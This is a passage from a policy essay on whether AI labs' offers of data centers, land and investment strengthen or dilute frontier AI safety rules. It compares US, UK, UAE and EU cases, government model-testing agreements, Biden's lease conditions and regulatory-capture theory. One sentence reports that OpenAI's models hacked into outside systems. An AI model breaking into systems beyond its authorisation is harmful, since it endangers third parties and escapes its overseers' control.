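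In the second, OpenAI would offer community compacts, which are commitments to the places that host its data centers, and propose state laws giving residents a meaningful say in how companies build these projects and what benefits the community receives. OpenAI wants people to call the buildings "AI compute campuses". Its model project is a large campus in Pike County, Ohio, with thousands of promised jobs.

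A town could enforce the compacts if they were contracts like Lancaster's. A state law would be stronger because it would also bind OpenAI's competitors. That is probably part of the appeal for OpenAI, since without one, competitors could benefit from the goodwill OpenAI spends money to build among residents.

OpenAI has put safety rules and data centers in one plan, but it isn't offering one in exchange for the other. Congress would decide on the safety rules, while towns and states would decide on the data centers, so a county commissioner in Ohio can't delay a building permit until Congress acts. The main link between the two parts is OpenAI's reputation, since voters who distrust the company are less likely to accept its data centers.

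The plan is a large change from March 2025, when Lehane wanted voluntary testing and protection from state rules. He told Axios that rapidly advancing capabilities had created the new urgency, which is plausible after a year in which OpenAI's own models hacked into outside systems. Hacker and Pierson's warning about business support for reform also applies. Lehane announced the plan when Axios expected Democrats to win the House, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose its own version first. The test will be whether OpenAI's bill also overrides state laws, and whether its lobbyists still support the limits once a committee has made them strict.

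The parts that need new laws have had little time to advance. The outgoing Congress returned on November 9 and its term ends on January 3, most state legislatures don't meet until January, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end in February.

### What would have happened without the investment

The Trump administration would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order even if the labs had promised no Stargate or American campuses and had just rented compute, because the party had promised to. It would probably have opposed state AI laws as well, since its officials already preferred not to regulate the companies. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Vance was still presenting cooperation with the companies as preferable to regulating them when the accord came out. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great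 experiment in self-rule*, wrote that Trump "has no interest in new regulations".

The administration's choice of which rules to attack also suggests that fear of losing investment was not its main motive. Publishing a safety plan costs a lab very little, and OpenAI kept expanding Stargate after California required one. Officials who mainly feared losing investment would have left such laws alone and opposed only limits on training. They attacked the mild laws too, probably because they disliked regulation in general and because the industry complained about following 50 sets of rules.

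Investment also did not protect a lab the administration disliked. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York. Three months later, Trump banned its products from the federal government.

The administration tightened its position in June and October 2026, when investment was higher than ever. Each time, it was responding to something a model had done or could do, such as finding software flaws or applying for visas. Incidents seem to have influenced policy more than investment did, although the administration only went from leaving the labs alone to asking for their cooperation.

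There is, however, a reasonable case that the investment made Trump less willing to back safety rules. By 2026 the data center boom was a large enough part of the US economy that any president would hesitate to back a rule that might halt construction. Lindblom's theory predicts this hesitation even if nobody makes an offer. It would have mattered most in September 2026, when most Americans wanted a slowdown, the labs had admitted to serious incidents, and senior Republican senators were drafting a bill that included a power to block models. Without the investment, backing that bill would have carried much less political risk, though Trump might still have refused.

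The administration also wanted to beat China in AI, and the effect of that motive is hard to separate from the effect of the investment. Officials who cared only about China would have welcomed the same data centers, which are needed to win that race, and resisted the same limits. The labs didn't create this motive, though Lehane appealed to it whenever he asked for something.

The investment probably explains little of the administration's general preference for voluntary rules and somewhat more of its reluctance to go further in the fall of 2026. This case is a weak test of whether infrastructure offers lead to lenient treatment, because the administration already agreed with the labs. A stronger test would be a government that wanted binding rules but also needed the construction, and so had to choose between them.

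## Infrastructure offers outside the United States

The US administration already disliked regulation when the labs made their promises. Britain is a better test of whether such offers affect safety policy, because its government had promised a law on frontier AI and also wanted data centers. The United Arab Emirates had money and energy but needed American permission to import chips. The European Union had already passed its AI Act when the labs began offering to build there.

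### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, aiming for ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). A partner government gets help building data centers on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return, it invests in the worldwide Stargate project, which OpenAI describes as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership".

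In the announcement's item on safety, OpenAI says it will keep investing in model controls and the physical security of data centers, and that it would like to explore ways for people around the world to have a democratic say in AI. The partner government gets no right to test a model or block its release.

Ten days later, OpenAI added a short, more specific paper on security. Under its terms, nobody gets access to OpenAI's models or systems without the company's approval. OpenAI assesses the risk of each new model before deploying it, because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, may rule out some locations. It also consults the US officials who run export controls. These terms matter for safety because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. But OpenAI makes all these judgments itself, and one of the paper's three guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced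 AI infrastructure in America.

### Britain's agreements and its missing AI bill

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which listed the laws it planned for the coming session of Parliament, Britain's new Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). More than two years later, there was still no bill.

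| Date | Agreements and data centers | The frontier AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | | The government promises legislation |
| February 2025 | Anthropic signs a memorandum | Ministers reportedly delay the bill until summer |
| June 2025 | | Ministers reportedly delay it by at least another year |
| July 2025 | OpenAI signs a memorandum | |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate UK | |
| April 2026 | OpenAI pauses Stargate UK | |
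| May 2026 | | The new King's Speech has no AI bill |
| December 2026 | | The business secretary rejects a law |

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the first agreement on February 13, 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between Anthropic and the UK government* (2025), published by Kyle's department, DSIT, is mostly about using AI to help people find government services. It also continues Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute and mentions Britain's "future infrastructure" in a single line.

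The OpenAI agreement says more about construction. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data centers faster planning approval, quicker grid connections and cheaper electricity. Under the agreement, OpenAI may also share more technical information with the institute. Both agreements are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither specifies a sum of money or mentions the bill.

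The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the day after Anthropic signed. There is little reason to think one event caused the other, although *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) put both in its headline. Anthropic's research with the institute was about dangerous abilities that the institute still tests for. The Trump administration is a likelier influence, since Vance had given his Paris speech that same week.

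The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had also delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Tech Monitor reported that by June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Both delays came before OpenAI's memorandum and Stargate UK, so neither agreement can have caused them. The hope of attracting such investment may have caused them, which is the kind of influence Lindblom described.

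### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a partnership with Nvidia and the data center company Nscale, in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The partners planned to install 8,000 chips in north-east England, possibly rising to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). By December 2025, the Abilene campus was running an estimated 100,000 chips.

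The two governments also signed a technology agreement during the visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* combined AI exports, secure infrastructure and cooperation between the two countries' AI testing institutes. Newspapers reported in December 2025 that Washington had suspended the deal because it was unhappy with Britain's food standards and digital services tax. The American government was therefore willing to withhold technology cooperation to change British rules, though those rules had nothing to do with AI safety.

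On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Knobloch reported in *High energy costs and regulations* that OpenAI gave no timeline but wanted to keep negotiating with the government.

This project was the closest an infrastructure offer came to being a bargaining chip in Britain. The government wanted it, OpenAI could withhold it, and OpenAI named regulation as a condition. But OpenAI meant copyright law, which determines whether labs can train models on British books and journalism without permission. The government had already shelved its safety bill, so it could not trade the bill for the project.

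OpenAI may also have had other reasons. Bloomberg linked the pause to the company's effort to cut spending before going public, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties were behind it. The energy explanation is fairly weak by Carnegie's figures, which show that even doubling electricity prices lowers the value of an American site by only about 4 percent. A company that is cutting back anyway loses nothing by blaming the host country's laws, and it may get a concession.

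### Losing access to the models

The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 listed 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The speech did include powers to let companies test products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules.

By the fall, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that his government was having trouble deciding how far to go. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no country could deal with AI alone (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

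A week later, the government proposed an amendment to its cybersecurity bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. The power would apply to a model used by an energy company that counts as critical infrastructure, for example, which makes it narrower than a frontier AI law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that further regulations and consultation would have to follow. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what Britain still lacked, including a legal power to get access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop a dangerous system.

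On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of AI models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might pass one and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

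The best-documented link between what labs supply and British safety policy is Reynolds's public statement, as a minister, that he opposed a safety law because companies might withhold their models. The statement was not about data centers, and nobody has reported that a lab threatened to withhold its models.

His fear may be exaggerated. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain doesn't, so such a law might account for at most a few percentage points of delayed or withheld releases. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, argued that Parliament could set terms for any AI sold in Britain, which would be a sale-based rule.

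The institute's early access is easier to lose. Labs grant it voluntarily, and a lab could stop while still selling to everyone else in the country. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there, but it would struggle to make an American company share a model still in development in California.

### Export licenses for the Emirates

In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first OpenAI for Countries agreement. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. They planned 1 gigawatt for Stargate and expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

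The project needed American approval because, since 2023, companies have had to get a license from the US Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. A license specifies who may receive which chips and how many, and can impose conditions. American officials worried mainly that China would get the chips or remote access to them. Microsoft had dealt with the same worry in 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave the US and UAE governments security assurances.

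In May 2025 the White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology. The UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large as those in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that would fill roughly a third of the first phase. American companies operating in the UAE need separate licenses.

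The deal between the United States and the Emirates was an explicit exchange of chips for investment and security. Washington had the leverage because it could refuse the chip licenses. The terms it announced covered theft, diversion to China and money. The Emirates had no frontier safety law to weaken, and preventing theft of chips and models makes dangerous AI somewhat harder for others to get.

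Licenses could also require safety testing. Chips need replacing every few years, so the host country would need new licenses and Washington would keep its leverage after the data center is built. However, the Commerce Department would regulate the data center's owner, and it would need a further condition to cover a lab that rents the chips.

OpenAI presented OpenAI for Countries as a way to spread "democratic AI". *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, a Financial Times opinion piece, pointed out that Freedom House gives the UAE 18 out of 100 for political freedom. It also questioned how much control partner governments would have over their data, since the 2018 US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

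War is now the main threat to the campus. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and its military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. In Carnegie's model, the UAE ranked first of ten countries for data center returns before the war. A short conflict would leave it slightly behind the United States, and a long one would drop it to sixth. By one estimate, insurers were charging $5 million for $100 million of war coverage, 19 times the earlier price. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues still described the Gulf's AI expansions as planned.

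### The European Union's delays and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has two sets of obligations that are easy to confuse. The duties on makers of general-purpose models, which cover most of what safety policy is about, began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. The other set covers high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these obligations, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

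The Commission's main reason for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. Osborne Clarke reported that the Commission was also still consulting in 2026 on how to decide which systems are high-risk. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules hurt Europe's competitiveness. The companies were mostly businesses that use AI, not frontier labs offering data centers.

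European officials wanted AI investment, which probably made them more receptive to complaints about competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large data centers with around 100,000 chips each. The fund received 76 expressions of interest, but by June 2026 no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute. This weak position could explain a general wish to look friendlier to AI companies, but it does not show that a lab traded a campus for a regulatory delay.

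Model makers can voluntarily sign the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. OpenAI used its statement about signing to promote OpenAI for Countries in Europe, but it didn't make either conditional on the other.

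Investment in Europe doesn't predict which labs signed the code. Meta refused, although it has data centers in Ireland, Denmark and Sweden. Google and Microsoft also have data centers in Europe, and both signed. Anthropic, which rented its compute, signed too. A simpler explanation is that signing makes it easier to satisfy the regulator, and that most labs had already published safety plans like those the code requires.

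Europe's clearest written link between compute and rules came in an August 2025 trade statement with the United States. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work toward security requirements in line with America's, to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern. The rules that accompanied chips to the UAE were also about leakage.

### What Carnegie would trade, and what it would keep

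Governments that negotiate one by one, as Britain and the UAE did, have little say over the models. *The Compute Coalition* proposes that democracies cooperate on AI infrastructure through a loose network instead of a formal organization. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk money into its territory. They also argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a country or bloc real influence if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

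They advise governments to offer faster permits and a higher place in the queue for grid connections to developers who meet certain criteria, such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades or making tax commitments. Britain could save developers a lot of time, because a typical project there takes about 34 months, ten more than in the United States, and its Growth Zones are supposed to cut the wait for a grid connection by up to five years.

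The paper advises against subsidizing data centers with cheap electricity or tax cuts. Electricity generally costs less than a tenth of an AI data center's revenue, so a discount does little to change a company's decision. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The owner would gain about as much by opening a year earlier, and faster approvals would probably cost taxpayers much less. The paper calls tax breaks that last for decades especially unwise when AI may change the economy quickly. By this reasoning, Britain should keep the faster connections in its Growth Zones and drop the discounted electricity.

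The democracies would speed up approval of each other's investments, do joint research on safety, and adopt common rules on transparency, outside testing and incident reports. Export rules would favor members that meet shared standards, such as those on data center security. The Biden administration tried to rank countries for access to chips, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating a new version with allies instead of imposing it on them.

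Common rules would address Reynolds's worry, since a lab could hardly withhold its models from every large democracy at once. They would also make it harder for a lab to avoid strict rules by building in a lenient country. But the paper suggests that members recognize each other's safety tests, which would let a lab get approval from whichever member tested least. The paper's examples of what governments could ask for in return for fast permits cover energy, the economy and taxes, so a government that wanted model testing would have to add that condition itself.

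The proposal also depends on the United States, where nearly all the labs concerned are based. Other democracies could agree on testing rules without the United States and apply them to every model sold in their markets. But they couldn't promise each other American chips, and by late 2026 the US government was still asking American labs for voluntary commitments.

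## The argument that the trade strengthens safety positions

Some people who want stricter rules for AI see the labs' need for land, power and contracts as a way to get such rules. They argue that a lab that supplies something a government needs gets access to the officials who make policy, and that a lab worried about safety uses that access to press its concerns. The rules would then turn out stricter than if the lab had kept its distance.

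The argument is mainly about what officials know. Legislators and their staff normally first see a frontier model when everyone else does. A lab that runs models on classified networks has employees with security clearances and knows which official to call, so when its researchers find a dangerous ability, they can demonstrate it within days. A lab that refuses to deal with the government leaves those conversations to competitors, who may care less about the danger. OpenAI's Lehane made a short version of this argument in June 2026, saying in GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* that developing AI safely would take "close partnership between government and industry".

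In another version of the argument, the government presses labs to improve their security. *Special Compute Zones*, a plan from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes regions where companies could quickly build data centers of 5 gigawatts or more. The institute argues that labs spend too little on protecting their models from theft because they are racing each other. A lab that paid for defenses against the best Chinese state hackers would fall behind rivals that didn't. But if the government gave faster permits and help with financing power plants only to companies with strong security, a lab with strong defenses would no longer be at a disadvantage. Arnab Datta makes the same proposal in *Compute in America*.

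### Agreements to test unreleased models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with labs that let its staff evaluate models before release. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

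The labs often give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then see what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

These agreements don't seem to have depended on any infrastructure offer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs five months before the Stargate announcement, and NIST mentioned no land, power or contracts when it announced the new agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge two months earlier, which might suggest that the pledge and the agreements were part of one deal. But Anthropic was still one of the center's partners, even though it had not signed the pledge and had just lost its Pentagon work.

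Britain is a better test, because OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the British government covered both data centers and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. That December, British officials were worried about losing the institute's early access to American models, so the institute evidently still had it after the pause.

Goodwill from other dealings may have made the labs easier to approach, as supporters of the trade could argue, but labs have their own reasons to accept testing. They learn from experts who know classified details about weapons and hacking, and they can tell customers and legislators that the government has examined their models.

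It is harder to show that testing leads to stricter rules. NIST calls the resulting product improvements voluntary, so the lab decides what to do about a bad result. The center may also be losing some independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

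The voluntary review that President Trump set up in June 2026 is even harder to judge from outside. Under his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on the models' hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also rules out using the program to create a mandatory license or approval.

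An earlier proposal set a 90-day review period, GovCIO Media reported. Shortening it to 30 days weakened the review, though it is unclear who wanted the change. Supporters could fairly say that few labs would volunteer for a three-month delay, so 30 days of testing is better than a longer period they would refuse.

The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders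 therefore can't tell whether the labs got anything in return for joining, or whether the tests have changed any model.

### Telling the government first about weak encryption

The best evidence that labs can get a warning to the right officials is a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on December 5, 2026. The labs announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

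On December 2, before the public heard from the labs, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The labs said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They are keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the labs and the administration had coordinated their public statements after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

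If the trade strengthens safety positions, it should help labs warn the government quietly and early enough for officials to act. But the labs mentioned no data center, permit or contract in their statement, and nobody has reported that one was involved. Anthropic shared its findings even though the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had excluded it as a supply chain risk. Officials listened because Anthropic had information the government urgently needed.

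Earlier work for the government may have helped a little. The NSA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos in April, so people at the two organizations probably already knew each other, which could have saved some time. But an agency responsible for protecting secret communications would have listened to any credible lab with this news.

The disclosure has not led to any new rule for AI companies. The government asked the people who run computer networks to change their encryption, a step that protects them against attacks by anyone's model, including a foreign one. The labs also used the statement to argue against regulatory limits. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a reasonable point about cryptography, where people come to trust a system after it survives repeated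 attacks.

### What labs ask for when officials listen

Access strengthens safety policy only if the lab asks for rules that would burden it. Anthropic asked Congress for more safeguards in June 2026, and in November OpenAI announced a campaign for "speed limits". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that leading labs have also proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly discussed the idea with the industry.

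FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. It can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and nearly all firms that sell securities to the public have to join. An AI version could therefore be quite strict if Congress made membership compulsory, or close to meaningless if it didn't. The proposal reached a cabinet secretary, but the agreement the labs and Trump signed in September was voluntary and created no such body.

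The government has acted on the labs' warnings mostly when the danger also threatened the government. In June, two months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Trump ordered agencies to strengthen their own computer defenses and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The classified tests he ordered cover only hacking, not biological weapons or models that evade human control, though the Commerce Department's agreements are broader.

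Access to officials probably helps a lab much less when it warns about AI systems improving themselves than when it warns about hacking. Officials can respond to a hacking warning by protecting their own networks, perhaps with the lab's products. But a lab that warns about self-improving AI is asking them to restrict the industry, including the companies that supply them, so the officials who buy the models would have to give something up.

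### Biden's terms for building on federal land

Governments can turn the labs' needs into rules more directly by attaching conditions to their help. President Biden tried this on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could lease federal land for frontier data centers. Companies competing for the sites had to describe the training they planned to do there and how they would secure it. The departments were to choose winners by June 30, 2025, with construction starting by January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027.

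The leases would include these terms, among others:

- Companies would follow government security standards for everything on the site, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
- The data center's owner or operator would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as the testing center was then called. The agreement would help the institute evaluate models that anyone developed, ran or stored on the site.
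- Companies would report who had invested in the project, and would limit the role of investors that the departments considered a security risk.
- Companies would commit to supplying models for national-security uses, at terms no worse for the government than market rates.
- Companies would obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. They would also pay all the costs, including grid upgrades and a market rent for the land.

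The security and testing terms were safety policy, and they would have been stricter than anything the labs had accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw from their 2024 testing agreements, but violating a lease term would have been a breach of contract. Google, Microsoft and xAI had no such agreements with the institute and didn't announce any until 16 months later.

The terms had gaps. The institute could evaluate a model but not stop its release, and the departments could leave out any term they judged not to be in the public interest. The duty to cooperate fell on whoever owned or operated the building. If a lease like this had covered Abilene, Oracle would have signed the testing agreement, even though the models running there belonged to OpenAI.

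The national-security term could have worked against a lab's own safety position. A government can use lease terms to remove a lab's limits as well as to require safety measures. Biden required "appropriate safeguards" but left open who would decide what was appropriate. If Anthropic had trained Claude on Defense Department land, its refusal to allow certain military uses might have put it in dispute with the department as its landlord as well as its customer.

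Companies might not have wanted the land on these conditions anyway. Anthropic later asked for the option of using federal sites when they would speed up permits, which suggests speed was the main attraction. The Institute for Progress criticized Biden for having no full plan to speed up permits and for insisting on clean power when gas turbines were the realistic near-term choice. The institute also thought the security requirements were too weak to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

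The safety terms were probably less expensive for companies than the energy terms. Testing a model takes some staff time, while a long wait for clean power could cost the owner far more in lost sales. Biden had combined the safety terms with an energy policy that gave companies a good reason to build on private land rather than federal land.

### What Trump put in its place

Trump left the order in force for six months, and in April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites. On July 23, he revoked the order and signed a new one, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

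The new order offers companies much more. Large projects, including those that cost at least $500 million, can get faster permits, sites on federal land and military bases, and possibly loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy their output. The order drops the earlier safety terms, with no requirement to let the government test models or to protect model weights.

The labs' requests don't fully explain this. OpenAI had asked the Energy Department for simple leases that May, and Anthropic wanted faster permits. Both had already agreed to testing, so the government could have granted these requests and kept the testing term.

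The administration was willing to impose conditions on companies. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) described the administration's policy as faster permits and access to federal land for companies that pay for their own power and grid upgrades. Officials attached these conditions because voters were complaining about electricity bills, but they attached none about AI models.

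Conditions in an executive order last only as long as a president wants them. If companies had signed leases before July 2025, the conditions would have become contract terms, though a later administration could still have chosen not to enforce them.

### Current proposals for conditions

Most current proposals to attach conditions to data centers don't address AI models. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* has one of the longest lists of conditions. Data centers that get federal support would have to pay the full cost of their electricity service, use renewable power, pay decent wages and report their water and energy use monthly. Their owners could not use the money to buy back shares, and executives could not earn more than $5 million a year until Congress or regulators had protected the public from the harm data centers do.

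Of the AI Now Institute's proposals, those for federal land come closest to addressing model safety. The institute would prefer to ban private data centers there. If Congress allowed data centers anyway, the institute would want them publicly owned and closed to weapons research, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. Like Anthropic's limits, these restrict use, but they would apply to a building instead of a model, so a company could do the same work elsewhere.

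The law firm King & Spalding summarizes two bills that Senator Warner introduced in July 2026. The first would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA could give advice but couldn't block the release, and a company that refused access would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market. The second would deny a tax break to AI data centers that lack a high environmental rating, and would require large data centers of all kinds to disclose their water and electricity use. Warner didn't make the tax break depend on giving the NSA access to models.

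A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which AI Now endorses, links infrastructure to safety policy more directly than any other proposal. It would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Labs would then have a strong reason to want a law, though they would care more about how soon it passed than how strict it was.

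| Proposal | What the government would grant or withhold | Terms on model safety | Terms on other public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Faster permits and help financing power plants | Protection of models against theft | Little beyond new energy technology |
| AI Now Institute | All federal support for data centers | None | Electricity costs, wages, clean energy, monthly reports |
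| Warner's tax bill | A faster tax deduction | None | Environmental rating |
| Warner's model bill | Nothing, since it applies to all developers | NSA access 21 days before release | None |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Permission to build | Depends on the law Congress passes | Depends on the law Congress passes |

Safety advocates could still borrow from the AI Now Institute's approach to enforcement. A company that broke a condition would automatically have to return a proportional share of the support, and its own claim of compliance wouldn't count as proof. Repeated violations would bring repayment with interest and a ban on future support. The institute drew on the experience of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized chip factories. Many of that law's conditions were not legally binding, and officials weakened them when they carried it out. A condition about model testing could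 be weakened in the same way, and few outsiders can judge whether a lab has tested a model properly.

### When the trade would strengthen the rules

The trade can strengthen safety policy only if the government already wants the safety rule. Biden and Trump both had land that companies wanted, but only Biden asked for testing in return.

The government also needs to offer something the lab can't get as quickly elsewhere. Federal land may not qualify, but an export license for chips or a nationwide tax break mostly would.

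The deal must also still benefit the lab after it meets the government's conditions, so security standards and outside testing are realistic, but a strict cap on training probably isn't. Conditions are therefore a good way to learn more about models and protect them better, but a poor way to slow development.

Warner's two bills show how such a trade could work. The tax break, called bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21 percent would save $2.1 billion either way. But if it discounts future money at 8 percent, getting the savings in the first year is worth about $290 million more than getting them in five equal yearly parts. The minimum fine for refusing the NSA access would be $36.5 million a year, so the fines would take nearly eight years to equal the value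 of the tax break.

Congress could therefore make the tax break depend on model access, either in addition to the fine or in place of it. The condition would apply across the country, and a later president couldn't revoke it by executive order. The law would also have to require companies that rent out servers to prove that the labs using them had given the NSA access to their models. King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends in January.

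## The argument that the trade dilutes safety positions

Critics of the labs expect the trade to weaken safety rules and describe three ways this could happen. Officials who want data centers might lose the will to regulate the companies that build them. A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute might stop supporting rules that could leave that compute idle. Politicians might also accept voluntary promises instead of a law.

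### Proving that an industry has captured its regulator

George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves and get it on terms that suit them, whereas most economists then assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Politicians provide these favors in return for votes and money. The industry tends to win because each company has a lot at stake, while a rule that costs each voter a few dollars isn't worth the time to study.

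Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. States where railroads mostly hauled freight over long distances, and so faced less competition from trucks, tended to allow heavier trucks. So did states where farmers owned many trucks.

This theory fits the frontier labs well, since there are only a few of them and a single rule could cost each one billions. It fits voters less well, since by the fall of 2026 most Americans told pollsters they worried about AI, and labs could not count on the public's inattention.

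Capture is easy to allege, because almost any rule that an industry can live with looks suspicious. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), therefore ask an accuser to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
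3. That the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have caused a good part of it.

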